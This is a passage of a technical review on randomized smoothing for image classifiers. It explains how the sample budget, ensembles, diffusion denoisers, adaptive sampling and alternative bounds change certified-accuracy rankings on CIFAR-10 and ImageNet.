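Giving every model the same number of samples, N, is often unfair, because a model with a lower noise level has a lower ceiling on its certified radius, and a model that takes longer to process each noisy copy gets more computing time. Some published tables also list results from different sample budgets side by side. A deployed system usually votes with far fewer samples than its certification used.

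### Zeros that come from the budget

The radius ceiling is a fixed multiple of σ, so halving the noise level halves the largest radius that a given budget can certify. With α = 0.001 the ceilings are:

| Noise level (σ) | N = 10,000 | N = 100,000 | N = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 0.38 | 0.46 | 0.52 |
| 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 1.09 |
| 0.5 | 1.60 | 1.91 | 2.17 |
| 1.0 | 3.20 | 3.81 | 4.35 |

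With 100,000 samples, a model with σ = 0.25 therefore scores zero at radius 1.0, however good it is. Even the 220,000 samples required for a radius of 4σ would certify only the safest inputs, because a single sample classified differently would prevent certification. An input with p_A = 0.99999 would get a unanimous vote about 11 per cent of the time. Cohen and colleagues report a more extreme case on CIFAR-10, where a model with σ = 0.12 certifies 60 per cent of images at radius 0.25 and none at 0.5. Certifying even one image at 0.5 would take about 450,000 samples.

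*Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers* (Horváth, Müller and colleagues, 2021) shows that a network can have zero certified accuracy at a large radius because too few samples were used. With 100,000 samples, a CIFAR-10 network trained with Consistency at σ = 0.5 had a certified accuracy of 16.4 per cent at radius 1.75 and zero at 2.0. Using a million samples raised these figures to 17.8 and 14.6 per cent. On ImageNet with σ = 1, increasing the budget from 100,000 to 300,000 samples raised a network's certified accuracy at radius 4.0 from zero to 11.4 per cent.

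#### Tables that report the best noise level

Many papers train a method at several noise levels and report only the best score at each radius. This hides most of the zeros, because a model with a higher σ supplies the reported score. That model would often have scored best even if the lower-σ model had been given more samples. At radius 2.0, Horváth and colleagues' Consistency network with σ = 1 scored 17.4 per cent with 100,000 samples, which is more than the σ = 0.5 network scored with a million.

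One exception is radius 1.75, where their SmoothAdv networks scored 23.4 per cent with σ = 0.5 and 22.4 per cent with σ = 1, a difference of five images out of 500. With 10,000 samples, the σ = 0.5 network could not have certified any images at that radius, so the table entry would have come from the σ = 1 network.

A row in such a table can also combine scores from several models while looking like the curve of one. *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) reports 45.3 per cent at radius 0.75 and 32.1 per cent at radius 1.0 on CIFAR-10, but these scores come from two different systems, so a user who deploys one of them does not get both. The first system uses σ = 0.25 and has an accuracy of 88.1 per cent at radius 0, while the second uses σ = 0.5 and has an accuracy of 77.0 per cent.

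The ceiling is also a quick check for mistakes. Cohen and colleagues' summary table for ImageNet lists the 19 per cent certified accuracy at radius 2.0 under σ = 0.5, which cannot reach that radius with 100,000 samples. Their detailed results show that the figure belongs to σ = 1.

#### A change of budget can change the best noise level

A smaller budget also hurts the lower noise level at radii just below the largest it can certify. At σ = 0.25, a radius of 0.75 is 3σ. With 100,000 samples, an image can have about 100 dissenting votes and still be certified at that radius, but with 10,000 it can have only three. At σ = 0.5, the same radius is only 1.5σ, and the required vote share is nearly the same for both budgets.

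Three papers have evaluated Carlini and colleagues' CIFAR-10 system, which removes the noise from each copy with a diffusion model (an image generator trained to undo noise) and then classifies the result with an ordinary classifier. *DensePure* (Xiao, Chen and colleagues, 2022) repeated the evaluation on 500 images as a baseline for its own method. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun and colleagues) repeated it with 10,000 samples.

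| Evaluation | N | Radius 0.5: σ = 0.25 (%) | Radius 0.5: σ = 0.5 (%) | Radius 0.75: σ = 0.25 (%) | Radius 0.75: σ = 0.5 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and colleagues | 100,000 | 63.0 | 53.4 | 45.3 | 41.8 |
| Xiao and colleagues | 100,000 | 56.2 | 50.4 | 41.6 | 40.2 |
| Sun and colleagues | 10,000 | 57.0 | 49.5 | 35.3 | 38.2 |

At radius 0.75, the lower noise level is better in both evaluations with 100,000 samples and worse in the one with 10,000. These evaluations were not a controlled experiment, and the first two rows differ by up to seven points at the same budget. But the last two rows are nearly equal at radius 0.5, where the budget matters little, and differ at radius 0.75 for σ = 0.25, where it matters a lot.

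The conversion described earlier gives a similar result. Cutting the budget to 10,000 samples should lower certified accuracy at radius 0.75 by about 5 points for the σ = 0.25 system and by less than 1 point for the σ = 0.5 system, which is enough to erase the 3.5-point lead in the first row.

### Ensembles and equal computing time

An ensemble of k networks combines their outputs, so it needs k forward passes (runs of one network on one image) for each noisy copy. At equal N, an ensemble of ten networks therefore uses ten times as much computation as a single member.

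Horváth and colleagues average the outputs of k networks that differ only in the random seed used in training. Noise changes each network's output, and averaging cancels part of that change. The variance falls to (1 + ζ(k − 1))/k of a single network's, where ζ, between 0 and 1, measures how strongly the networks' outputs vary together. When the average output favours the right class, lower variance means fewer wrong votes and a higher p_A.

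The fraction cannot fall below ζ, so the first few networks bring most of the benefit. For small networks with Gaussian training at σ = 0.25, ACR was 0.434 for one network, 0.486 for three, 0.500 for five and 0.517 for fifty.

Extra samples only make the estimate of the existing p_A more precise. For one CIFAR-10 image, starting from a single network and 1,000 samples, Horváth and colleagues calculated that using an ensemble of fifty networks would raise the expected certified radius by 191 per cent, while taking fifty times as many samples would raise it by 28 per cent. They expect the ensemble's advantage to be largest for inputs near the decision boundary, while for p_A close to 1 the number of samples matters more.

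The paper's abstract says that ensembles of 3 to 10 networks improve ACR by 5 to 21 per cent over their best member, but some gains reported in the paper are smaller. With SmoothAdv on CIFAR-10, an ensemble of ten networks improved ACR by 3 per cent at σ = 0.5 and 1 per cent at σ = 1.

Horváth and colleagues also ran the comparison at equal cost, by giving a single network as many extra samples as the ensemble had extra networks. These are the ACRs:

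| Training and dataset | One network, N = 100,000 | One network, same cost as the ensemble | Ensemble, N = 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, CIFAR-10 (σ = 0.5, ten networks) | 0.535 | 0.552 | 0.648 |
| Consistency, CIFAR-10 (σ = 0.5, ten networks) | 0.708 | 0.752 | 0.756 |
| Consistency, ImageNet (σ = 1, three networks) | 1.022 | 1.060 | 1.108 |

The extra samples recover only 15 per cent of the ensemble's gain with Gaussian training, but 92 per cent with Consistency on CIFAR-10, so nearly all of the ensemble's ACR advantage in the second case could have come from its extra computation. Consistency leaves more inputs with a p_A near 1, where the radius keeps growing with N.

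The Consistency ensemble has higher certified accuracy than the single network with a million samples at every listed radius up to 1.75, by between 0.6 and 4.2 points. At radius 2.0 the single network scores 14.6 per cent and the ensemble zero, because the ensemble cannot certify radii above 1.91. Most of the single network's gain in ACR comes from radii above that limit. For perturbations of length 1, the ensemble is the better choice, even though the two are almost level on ACR.

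The result also depends on the total computation allowed. If the limit is 100,000 forward passes per image, the number usually used to certify one network, the ensemble of ten gets only 10,000 samples. Converting its published scores to that sample count gives an ACR of about 0.68 for Consistency training, below the single network's 0.708. For Gaussian training, the converted ACR is about 0.60, still well above the single network's 0.535.

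An ensemble of k networks can take less than k times the computation of one network. Horváth and colleagues stopped evaluating networks once the first few agreed on a class. With ten Consistency networks at σ = 0.25, stopping when the first two agreed made certification 3.25 times as fast and gave an ACR of 0.576, compared with 0.583 for the full ensemble and 0.546 for one network.

The number of forward passes is an imperfect measure of compute because networks differ in size. An ensemble of three 20-layer networks with Gaussian training had a higher ACR than one 110-layer network at σ = 0.25 (0.486 against 0.450), with less than half as many parameters in total.

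### Denoisers

Diffusion models make each sample much slower to process. On CIFAR-10, Carlini and colleagues' system processes 825 noisy copies a second on an NVIDIA A100 graphics card. At that rate, 100,000 copies take two minutes per image, and the full test set takes two weeks at one noise level. Cohen and colleagues needed 15 seconds per image on an older card.

On ImageNet, the denoiser has 552 million parameters and the classifier has 305 million. Carlini and colleagues report a latency of 1.5 seconds per image at a batch size of 32. Even if 1.5 seconds is the time for a whole batch, processing 10,000 copies of one image takes about eight minutes.

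Carlini and colleagues run the diffusion model only once per copy. The usual procedure removes noise in many small steps and, as Hedayatnia and colleagues note, needs more computation as the number of steps grows. More steps can improve accuracy if they add no fresh randomness. One such method, which runs the diffusion model 35 times per image, raised a standard CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy on denoised images at σ = 1 from 35.8 to 53.8 per cent. An evaluator could have used the same computation for roughly 35 times as many samples, but more samples would not have corrected the base classifier's mistakes.

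DensePure runs the diffusion model 400 times for each noisy copy, where Carlini and colleagues run it once. It denoises each copy 40 times, using ten steps each time, and takes a majority vote over the 40 resulting labels. On ImageNet, Xiao and colleagues drew 10,000 noisy copies per image, which comes to 4 million diffusion runs. They acknowledge that this requires a lot of computation and also tested a lighter setting with ten votes and two steps.

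At equal N, DensePure beats Carlini and colleagues' method by 11.2 points on ImageNet at radius 2.0 with σ = 1. But with as many diffusion runs as DensePure used, Carlini and colleagues' method could have drawn 4 million samples per image. That would have raised the largest radius it can certify from 3.20σ to about 4.64σ, so its σ = 0.5 version could have certified images at radius 2.0, where its published score is zero. The extra samples would probably not close the gap at small radii, where 10,000 samples already estimate p_A well enough.

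The difference in running time is smaller for methods that choose a noise level for each input. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* reports that certifying one CIFAR-10 image with N = 10,000 takes 14.07 seconds for standard smoothing and 22.58 seconds for Sun and colleagues' method, which must certify its choice of noise level as well as the class. Standard smoothing could draw about 16,000 samples in the longer time, but this would raise the largest radius it can certify only from 3.20σ to 3.33σ, so equal N is close to a fair comparison here.

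### Different budgets in one table

Carlini and colleagues certified with 100,000 samples on CIFAR-10 but 10,000 on ImageNet. They cite Cohen and colleagues for this procedure, but that paper used 100,000 on both datasets. Their ImageNet table lists their results beside scores copied from earlier papers and has no column for the number of samples. The copied rows include Cohen and colleagues' models and Horváth and colleagues' ensembles, both certified with 100,000 samples. Xiao and colleagues used the same sample counts as Carlini and colleagues on each dataset and also copied the older scores, except for the baseline they reran.

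The mismatch puts the newer methods at a disadvantage, so it can't explain their leads on ImageNet. At radius 0.5, Carlini and colleagues report 71.1 per cent, compared with 57.0 for the best earlier method in their table, and their score would have been slightly higher with 100,000 samples.

Their shortfall at radius 3.0 is harder to interpret. They certify 13.1 per cent of images there, which they describe as 7 points below the state of the art. They suggest that diffusion models "hallucinate" when the noise is heavy, replacing the original object. But radius 3.0 is 3σ for their σ = 1 system, so with the smaller budget an image can again have at most three dissenting votes and still be certified.

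Interpolating between their published scores at radii 2.0 and 3.0 suggests that they would have certified about 16 per cent with 100,000 samples, in which case the budget explains about 3 of the 7 points. This estimate is rough because converting a small budget to a large one is unreliable near the ceiling. Xiao and colleagues got 19.0 per cent when they reran the same method on 500 images, so differences between evaluations can be at least as large as the effect of the budget.

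*Dual Randomized Smoothing* avoids the problem by using 10,000 samples for its own method and every baseline. Its scores can be compared with each other but not with older scores. At σ = 0.5 and radius 1.75, for example, its baseline has a score of zero, while Horváth and colleagues report 5.0 to 25.0 per cent for their CIFAR-10 models with 100,000 samples.

### Certifying with many samples, deploying with few

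A certificate applies to the ideal smoothed classifier, but a deployed system takes a vote over n noisy copies of the input, and n is usually small because a larger n makes each prediction slower. Maho, Furon and Le Merrer (2022) stress in *Randomized Smoothing Under Attack* that these are two different classifiers, and that the deployed one can give different answers when run repeatedly on the same input.

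The difference matters most near the edge of the certified radius. The correct class may have a probability only just above one half there, so a vote over few samples can easily pick the wrong class. Cohen and colleagues warn that an adversary could exploit this to make the system abstain often.

The size of the effect follows from the worst case in the original proof. If an input has a certified radius R, then after a perturbation of length d its class still has a probability of at least Φ((R − d)/σ). For a vote of n copies to give that class a majority 99.9 per cent of the time, this probability has to exceed a threshold, and the guaranteed distance shrinks accordingly:

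| Votes per prediction (n) | Probability needed | Distance lost from the certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.91 | 1.34σ |
| 100 | 0.65 | 0.39σ |
| 1,000 | 0.55 | 0.12σ |
| 10,000 | 0.516 | 0.04σ |

For a system with 100 votes, the relevant certified accuracy is therefore the one at r + 0.39σ, which can change which model is better. In the earlier comparison at σ = 0.25, Gaussian training led SmoothAdv by 1.1 points at radius 0.25. With 100 votes per prediction, the relevant radius is about 0.35, where SmoothAdv leads by roughly 62 per cent to 60 per cent.

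An attacker faces a similar margin on the other side of the boundary. Maho and colleagues show that to fool the system reliably, not just half the time, the attacker has to push the input some distance past it. That distance grows as the system takes fewer votes.

They also attacked smoothed ImageNet classifiers with three methods that see only the returned label. The attacks needed perturbations far larger than the certified radii. They were less effective when the system used fewer votes, because they begin by searching for the exact point where the label changes, and a small random vote makes that point harder to find. A higher noise level reduced accuracy without adding much protection. The settings that produce large certificates, many samples and a high σ, therefore did not work best in practice.

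This evidence covers only three attacks, each limited to 2,000 queries. An attacker with more queries could repeat each query and average out the randomness, and an attacker with access to the network would not need to search this way. Using few votes may make some attacks harder, but it also weakens the guarantee the defender can give.

The compute per sample also matters more in deployment, because it is needed for every prediction. Suppose a system can run 100 forward passes per prediction. One Consistency network gets 100 votes, while an ensemble of ten gets 10. With σ = 0.5 on CIFAR-10, interpolating Horváth and colleagues' scores suggests that the single network can guarantee a reliable correct vote on about 57 per cent of unperturbed images and the ensemble on about 46 per cent. The ensemble has the higher certified accuracy at every listed radius when both use 100,000 samples, but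 the single network is the safer choice when only 100 forward passes are available.

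## Can adaptive sampling remove the dependence on the budget?

Adaptive sampling can nearly remove the dependence on the budget for certified accuracy at one chosen radius, but not for the average certified radius (ACR). To certify one radius, an evaluator only has to find out whether p_A is above a threshold. Enough samples will almost always settle this, and sampling can then stop. ACR depends on how large each input's certified radius is. When all the votes for an input agree, each further agreeing vote increases that radius, so sampling has no natural stopping point and the evaluator still has to choose a maximum number of samples.

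Other methods keep N fixed and calculate a larger radius from the same votes, or replace most of the votes with an approximation. They also save computation, but they can themselves change rankings.

### Choosing a sample size for each input

Chen and colleagues choose a sample size for each input so that the certified radius falls short of the one from a large maximum budget by no more than a set limit. With a maximum of 100,000 samples and a limit of 0.05, the procedure is:

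1. Draw 1,000 noisy copies, take the most frequent class as the guess, and compute a rough interval for p_A.
2. For each end of the interval, look up the smallest sample size that keeps the loss of radius within 0.05, and use the larger of the two. The lookup table depends only on σ, α, the maximum and the limit, so the evaluator can compute it once in advance.
3. Draw the rest of the samples and compute the Clopper–Pearson bound from all of them, including the first 1,000.

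They tested this on 500 ImageNet images with σ = 1. The standard run with 100,000 samples per image took 962 minutes. The table compares input-specific sampling with a uniform budget that takes the same time:

| Procedure | Average samples | Minutes | ACR | Radius 1.0 (%) | Radius 3.0 (%) | Radius 3.5 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input-specific, maximum 100,000 | 25,987 | 250 | 0.958 | 31.8 | 17.4 | 13.4 |
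| Uniform | 26,000 | 250 | 0.917 | 32.6 | 16.6 | 0 |
| Input-specific, maximum 500,000 | 104,037 | 999 | 1.015 | 32.2 | 17.4 | 13.4 |
| Uniform | 104,200 | 1,000 | 0.976 | 32.6 | 17.4 | 13.4 |

Input-specific sampling raises ACR by about 4 per cent for the same amount of computation, mainly because it gives more samples to inputs with a high p_A. An image with a unanimous vote gets about 82,000 samples when the maximum is 100,000. Images with a lower p_A get fewer, which slightly reduces certified accuracy at small radii. The reduction was larger on CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.25, where certified accuracy at radius 0.5 fell from 52.0 per cent with a uniform budget to 49.4 per cent. A 0.05 loss in radius is a fifth of σ when σ = 0.25, but a twentieth when σ = 1.

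All four rows describe the same model, so a table that used different procedures for different models could easily rank them wrongly. Using input-specific sampling for every model does not remove the dependence on the budget. Raising the maximum from 100,000 to 500,000 samples increased this model's ACR by 6 per cent, and a model with fewer confident inputs would gain less.

The limit on lost radius gives a rough idea of how far a ranking can move. If no input loses more than 0.05 and the model classifies 41 per cent of images correctly, its ACR can fall by at most 0.02. A fall of that size would exceed the gaps in the closest published comparisons. The three best methods on ImageNet at σ = 1 are within 0.007 of one another, and preserving a 0.007 lead would require a limit of about 0.017.

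#### Does the certificate still hold?

Reusing the first samples weakens the usual proof. The Clopper–Pearson bound assumes that the evaluator fixed N beforehand, but here N depends on the first 1,000 votes, which then count again in the final bound. Chen and colleagues prove that their rule keeps the loss of radius within the limit, but not that the final bound still lies below p_A with probability 1 − α.

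The error this causes is probably small. When the rule limits the absolute loss, a first sample that overestimates p_A usually leads to a larger total, and the extra samples reduce the overestimate. Under a normal approximation with p_A = 0.9 and σ = 1, the true failure probability is about 0.00096 instead of 0.001. When the rule limits the relative loss, a first sample that overestimates p_A can lead to a smaller total, and the failure probability rises to about 0.00105 for p_A between 0.6 and 0.8.

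Near-ties are a larger problem because, if two classes each have a probability of almost exactly one half, either could get a false certificate by luck, so the failure probability can approach 2α. Using the first 1,000 votes only to choose the class and sample size, and computing the bound from fresh votes, would restore the guarantee. In the ImageNet experiment, this would have increased the average number of samples by about 4 per cent.

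Voráček criticises a different part of the method, its control of the lost radius, which he calls heuristic. He does not discuss whether the certificate itself remains valid. The rule assumes that the share of votes equals p_A exactly at both sample sizes, but real votes fluctuate. For an image with p_A = 0.9 at σ = 1, the radius would fall short by more than 0.05 in about 40 per cent of runs. The largest loss that Chen and colleagues report equals the limit in every experiment, which suggests that they calculated it from the formula.

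### Testing one radius in stages

Horváth and colleagues ask only whether an input is robust at a radius r chosen in advance. They first guess the class from a separate sample, as CERTIFY does, and then test the guess in up to four stages of 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 120,000 samples. Each stage has three possible outcomes:

- If the lower confidence bound is high enough for radius r, certify the input.
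- If an upper confidence bound is too low for radius r, give up.
- Otherwise, discard the votes and draw a larger fresh sample.

An input that is still undecided after the last stage gets no certificate. Each of the four stages may wrongly certify an input with probability at most α/4, which keeps the total probability at most α. A second error rate, β, limits the chance of giving up on a robust input. Both rates are set to 0.001.

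For r = σ, the threshold for p_A is 0.841. The first stage certifies the input with 96 or more votes out of 100 and gives up with 70 or fewer. A single test with 100 samples would need 95 votes to certify, so dividing α raises the requirement by one vote. At the largest radii, dividing α would lower the radius ceiling, so the last stage uses 120,000 samples instead of 100,000.

The next table shows the share of CIFAR-10 images that each stage settled at σ = 0.25:

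| Training | Radius | 100 samples (%) | 1,000 (%) | 10,000 (%) | 120,000 (%) | Certified accuracy (%) | Reduction in samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 0.25 | 75.4 | 16.0 | 5.6 | 3.0 | 60.0 | 20-fold |
| Consistency | 0.25 | 84.8 | 10.8 | 2.6 | 1.8 | 66.0 | 34-fold |
| Gaussian | 0.75 | 48.8 | 11.6 | 29.4 | 10.2 | 30.2 | 6-fold |
| Consistency | 0.75 | 32.4 | 8.2 | 49.4 | 10.0 | 46.4 | 5-fold |

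The savings are smaller at radius 0.75, which is 3σ. Certifying that radius takes more than 6,000 unanimous votes, so the first two stages can only rule inputs out.

The share of inputs that reach the last stage shows whether more samples could reverse a ranking. At radius 0.25, Consistency leads Gaussian training by 6 points. Only 3 per cent of images reached the last stage under Gaussian training, so a larger last stage could raise its score to at most about 63 per cent, below Consistency's 66 per cent. Certified accuracy from a single fixed budget is not enough to check this.

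The evaluator has to choose the radius r first, and the test only shows whether the input can be certified at r. A certified accuracy curve therefore needs a separate test at each radius, and the method gives no ACR.

### Bounds that stay valid after every sample

Keeping all the votes and stopping as soon as the answer is clear would be more efficient, but ordinary confidence bounds are not valid under repeated checks. Each bound has a 0.1 per cent chance of being too high, so the chance that at least one is too high grows with the number of checks. If an input's p_A is exactly at the threshold and the evaluator checks after every sample from the 100th to the 100,000th, the chance that at least one bound is too high, producing a false certificate, is about 3 per cent. This is thirty times the intended rate, and it would rise to 100 per cent if the checks continued forever.

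A confidence sequence solves this problem. It gives a bound after every sample, and the probability that all of these bounds are correct is at least 1 − α. The evaluator can therefore stop at any time, for any reason, and still have a valid certificate. Voráček constructs confidence sequences in two ways.

#### Checking at every doubling

The first construction computes a new bound only when the number of samples reaches a power of two. At 2^k samples, the bound may fail with probability

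α/(k(k + 1)).

Since 1/(k(k + 1)) equals 1/k − 1/(k + 1), these allowances add up to α over an unlimited number of checks. Between checks, the last bound remains valid.

Checking after every sample would split the same α among far more bounds, so each would have to be much more conservative. With doubling, the evaluator always has a bound that uses at least half of the votes so far. Voráček proves that the width of the resulting interval shrinks like √((log(1/α) + log log t)/t) after t samples, which is the best possible rate up to a constant factor.

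Allowing early stopping makes the bound looser. At 2^17 samples, or about 131,000, the allowance is α/306, which puts the bound about 4.5 standard deviations below the observed share of votes, compared with 3.09 for an ordinary bound. Reaching the same precision therefore takes about twice as many samples. Early stopping saves far more samples than this on most inputs, but an input that can't stop early takes more than it would with an ordinary bound.

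#### Betting against a probability

The second construction tests each candidate value p for the true probability with an imaginary betting game. A gambler starts with one unit of money and splits all of it between two bets on the next vote. A winning bet on the guessed class pays 1/p times the stake, and one against it pays 1/(1 − p) times. If p is the true probability, these odds are fair and no strategy makes money on average.

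If H of the first t votes went to the class, the gambler bets a share q̂ = (H + ½)/(t + 1) of their money on the class and the rest against it. The next vote multiplies the gambler's money by q̂/p if it goes to the class and by (1 − q̂)/(1 − p) otherwise. By Ville's inequality, the chance of ever reaching 1/α units in a fair game is at most α. The evaluator can therefore rule out p at α = 0.001 when the gambler reaches 1,000 units.

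The bets do not depend on p, so the same sequence of votes can be used to test every candidate value. The values not ruled out form an interval whose lower end is the confidence bound. Unanimous votes rule out a threshold of 0.841 after 55 samples, compared with 40 when N is fixed in advance.

#### Measured savings

Voráček compared both constructions with the staged test on CIFAR-10 at σ = 1, and repeated the experiment after retraining the network. The table gives the average number of samples needed to decide whether an image is robust at a given radius:

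| Network | Radius | Staged test | Doubling | Betting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5 | 1,976 | 635 | 531 |
| First | 1.25 | 3,593 | 2,557 | 2,169 |
| First | 2.0 | 4,623 | 2,670 | 2,130 |
| Retrained | 0.5 | 4,150 | 2,665 | 2,206 |
| Retrained | 1.25 | 2,266 | 1,674 | 1,665 |
| Retrained | 2.0 | 4,760 | 3,717 | 3,932 |

Betting needed 1.2 to 3.7 times fewer samples than the staged test, and at least 25 times fewer than the standard 100,000. The average number of samples varies a lot between networks. At radius 0.5, the retrained network needed four times as many as the first, probably because a few more of its images lay close to the threshold. Such images can need thousands of times more samples than the rest and so dominate the average.

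Lin and colleagues later timed several methods on CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5, using networks trained with noise. Standard certification took 9.8 seconds per image, and the betting method took 1.2 seconds. The certified accuracies of these two methods differed by at most 0.6 points at every radius tested. Input-specific sampling took 6.6 seconds per image and scored about 2 points below standard certification at every radius.

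### What a ranking means when N is free

Standard practice fixes N and α, so the chance of wrongly refusing a certificate varies from input to input. Voráček instead fixes both α and that chance, and lets N vary.

If adaptive sampling continues until each input has an answer, the required vote share no longer includes a safety margin, and certified accuracy at radius r becomes the height of the p_A curve at exactly Φ(r/σ). The order of two models then depends only on their p_A curves at that probability, apart from the small share of wrong answers that the error rates allow.

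In the earlier comparison at σ = 0.25 and radius 0.25, the order of Gaussian training and SmoothAdv depended on the budget. Without the margin, Gaussian training would lead by about 1.2 points. Sampling until each image was settled would give roughly the same lead, whatever the average number of samples.

Some inputs will still remain undecided. An input exactly at the threshold can never be decided, and one that is 0.001 above a threshold of 0.841 needs nearly 3 million samples, so in practice the evaluator has to set a maximum. For Gaussian training in this example, about 1 per cent of images would still be undecided after 100,000 samples, and about a third of a per cent after a million. SmoothAdv has fewer images near the threshold, so about half a per cent would be undecided after 100,000 samples. Even if every undecided image were resolved in SmoothAdv's favour, Gaussian training would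 keep its lead.

A maximum budget therefore matters much less here than in standard certification, because it affects only the undecided inputs and the evaluator knows how many there are. The share of undecided inputs can be much higher at large radii, because a maximum too low to certify the radius would leave every confidently classified input undecided.

#### Why this does not work for ACR

ACR is calculated from the length of each radius, so the evaluator has to decide how precise each estimate should be. One option is to sample until the interval for p_A is narrower than a fixed width. Voráček tried this with the CIFAR-10 network. With the betting method, reaching a width of 0.03 took about 21,000 samples per image, and reaching 0.01 took about 200,000, twice the standard budget.

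Even then, the radii are not equally precise. An interval for p_A from 0.60 to 0.61 corresponds to radii that differ by 0.03σ, but for an interval from 0.985 to 0.995 the difference is 0.41σ. Limiting the width of the radius interval instead would treat these inputs alike, but an input with p_A = 1 would never meet the limit because its true radius is infinite. The evaluator could solve this by ignoring everything beyond some maximum radius. That choice would affect the ranking much as the sample budget does now, although it would at least be explicit.

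### Getting more from the same votes

#### Randomised bounds

The randomised Clopper–Pearson bound, which raises the radius ceiling slightly, also applies when some votes disagree. Given k votes for the class, it is the value of p at which

P(more than k votes) + w × P(exactly k votes) = α,

where w is a random number between 0 and 1. With w = 1 this is the ordinary bound. Voráček proves that its failure probability is exactly α for every p_A, and that no other valid bound is better at ruling out values below the true probability.

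The gain is greatest for inputs near the ceiling, so the randomised bound slightly favours models that have many of them. It also creates a problem for ACR, because if all votes agree and w is below α, no value of p satisfies the equation and the calculated radius is infinite. This should happen to about one in a thousand unanimous inputs. An evaluator who averages radii therefore needs to cap them, and should not be able to redraw w after seeing the result.

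#### Bounds on the two leading classes

Using the runner-up's probability, p_B, can make a much larger difference. The full theorem gives a radius of

(σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

CERTIFY simplifies the formula by setting p_B to 1 − p_A, which discards part of this radius when the other votes are spread over several classes. In the earlier example with p_A = 0.45 and p_B = 0.25, CERTIFY should abstain, but the full formula gives a radius of 0.27σ.

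Two models with the same p_A curve can therefore have different certified radii. Suppose both give the correct class a probability of 0.6 on every input. If the first gives the remaining 0.4 to one class and the second splits it equally among four, their radii are 0.25σ and 0.77σ. CERTIFY would score them equally at any budget, and an ordering proved from their p_A curves would no longer apply.

In one test on CIFAR-10 at σ = 1, Voráček found that switching to the two-class formula raised a model's ACR from 0.50 to 0.61. This 22 per cent increase is larger than nearly all the gaps between training methods in published tables.

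The difficulty is that the evaluator must bound several probabilities at once. The most cautious approach divides α by the number of classes. On ImageNet, with 1,000 classes and 10,000 samples, this lowers the radius ceiling from 3.20σ to 2.99σ, so the most confident inputs lose radius. Delattre, Caillon and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing*, reduce this cost by grouping classes:

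1. Draw 100 samples. Put the most frequent class and the runner-up in groups of their own, and all other classes in a third group.
2. If the third group has more votes than the runner-up, move its most frequent class into a separate group. Repeat until it no longer does.
3. Draw 10,000 fresh samples. Compute a lower bound for the top class and an upper bound for every other group, dividing α by the number of groups.
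4. Use the highest of the upper bounds as p_B.

There are usually three to five groups. With three, the ceiling is 3.16σ, close to the ordinary 3.20σ.

Delattre and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. At high noise levels, where votes are more spread out, both two-class methods certified more images than CERTIFY's one-class bound. At low noise levels, the one-class bound was better, and the grouping method came close. They show these results only as curves, so the size of the gain is hard to judge. Because the gain depends on σ, changing the bound could change which noise level looks best, even with the same models and votes.

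They also object to how Voráček divides α between the top class and whichever other class gets the most votes. They argue that he should allow for every class that might have come second, and give a counterexample in which the intervals fail too often.

His method seems sound if a separate first sample has already fixed the top class. The class that comes second in the count has at least as many votes as the true runner-up, so its upper bound is at least as high, and a single error allowance covers both. The objection is stronger if the evaluator picks the top class from the same votes that determine the bounds. The practical difference is small, since dividing α by five instead of two moves each bound from 3.29 to 3.54 standard deviations.

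### Replacing the votes with an approximation

#### Laplace-Bridged Smoothing

Some methods from 2026 avoid most of the sampling. Lin and colleagues run the network once on the original image and estimate mathematically how it would respond to noise. Their method, Laplace-Bridged Smoothing, has four steps:

1. Calculate how the network's internal features change when the image changes slightly.
2. Assume that this response is linear, so that the scores for the classes follow an approximately Gaussian distribution under noise.
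3. Replace this with a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over sets of probabilities that add up to one.
4. Draw 100,000 samples from the Dirichlet distribution, count how often the guessed class comes first, and compute a Clopper–Pearson bound and a radius as usual.

Step 4 takes little compute because it does not use the network. Certifying a CIFAR-10 image took 0.7 seconds instead of 9.8, and on a Raspberry Pi, a small low-cost computer, the time for one network fell from 691 seconds to 1.4 seconds.

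The confidence level covers only the sampling in step 4. It limits the chance that the bound is too high for the Dirichlet distribution, which may differ from the network's real behaviour under noise. Lin and colleagues prove that the error in step 3 becomes small when the scores vary little, but their proof does not cover the linear assumption in step 2. The certificate does not account for either error. Drawing more samples would make the estimate for the approximation more precise, but would not correct these errors.

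The results reported for Laplace-Bridged Smoothing suggest that its error can be very large. For CIFAR-10 networks trained without noise, at σ = 0.5 and radius 0, standard certification with 100,000 samples gave a certified accuracy of 8.4 per cent, while Laplace-Bridged Smoothing gave 85.4 per cent. Direct sampling measures each class probability to within about half a percentage point, so sampling error cannot explain the difference. If both results come from the same network, then for at least 77 per cent of all images the method certified the correct class even though direct sampling did not find a majority for it. Those certificates do not hold for the smoothed classifier, and the score should not be ranked alongside scores from direct sampling.

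#### Weaker guarantees

A method can also score higher because it allows a higher failure probability. RRISE, by Park and colleagues, is another 2026 method that aims to replace most of the sampling. In the measurements near the threshold described earlier, they used a failure probability of 0.25, 250 times the usual value. With 10,000 samples, this change alone raises the radius ceiling from 3.20σ to 3.64σ. Scores at the two failure probabilities are not comparable, even for the same model and the same votes.

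Proxy certificates replace the sampled bound with a prediction that takes less compute. Some come with a marginal guarantee, which limits the share of false certificates on average over inputs, usually assuming that new inputs resemble those used to calibrate the method. CERTIFY's guarantee applies to each input separately.

A method whose marginal guarantee allows one false certificate per thousand inputs could still give a false certificate to every image of one rare kind. CERTIFY would give any such image a false certificate in at most one run in a thousand. The difference matters for security because an attacker can choose which images to submit.

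A guarantee for each input implies the same guarantee on average, but the reverse is not true. An evaluator could therefore compare the two kinds of method on the average guarantee, provided that their error rates match. If the proxy certifies more images, it is better at meeting the weaker guarantee, but this result does not show how many images it could certify under the stronger one.

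## How should an evaluation choose and report its budget?

An evaluation should choose its sample budget from the largest radius that matters and the smallest gap between models that it has to detect. At radii up to about 2σ, 10,000 samples on each of 5,000 images usually give a more reliable order than 100,000 samples on each of 500 images, for the same amount of computation. A sound comparison has six steps:

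1. Decide what the ranking is for: one radius, a range of radii, or a system with a known deployment budget.
2. Choose N from the largest radius and the smallest gap.
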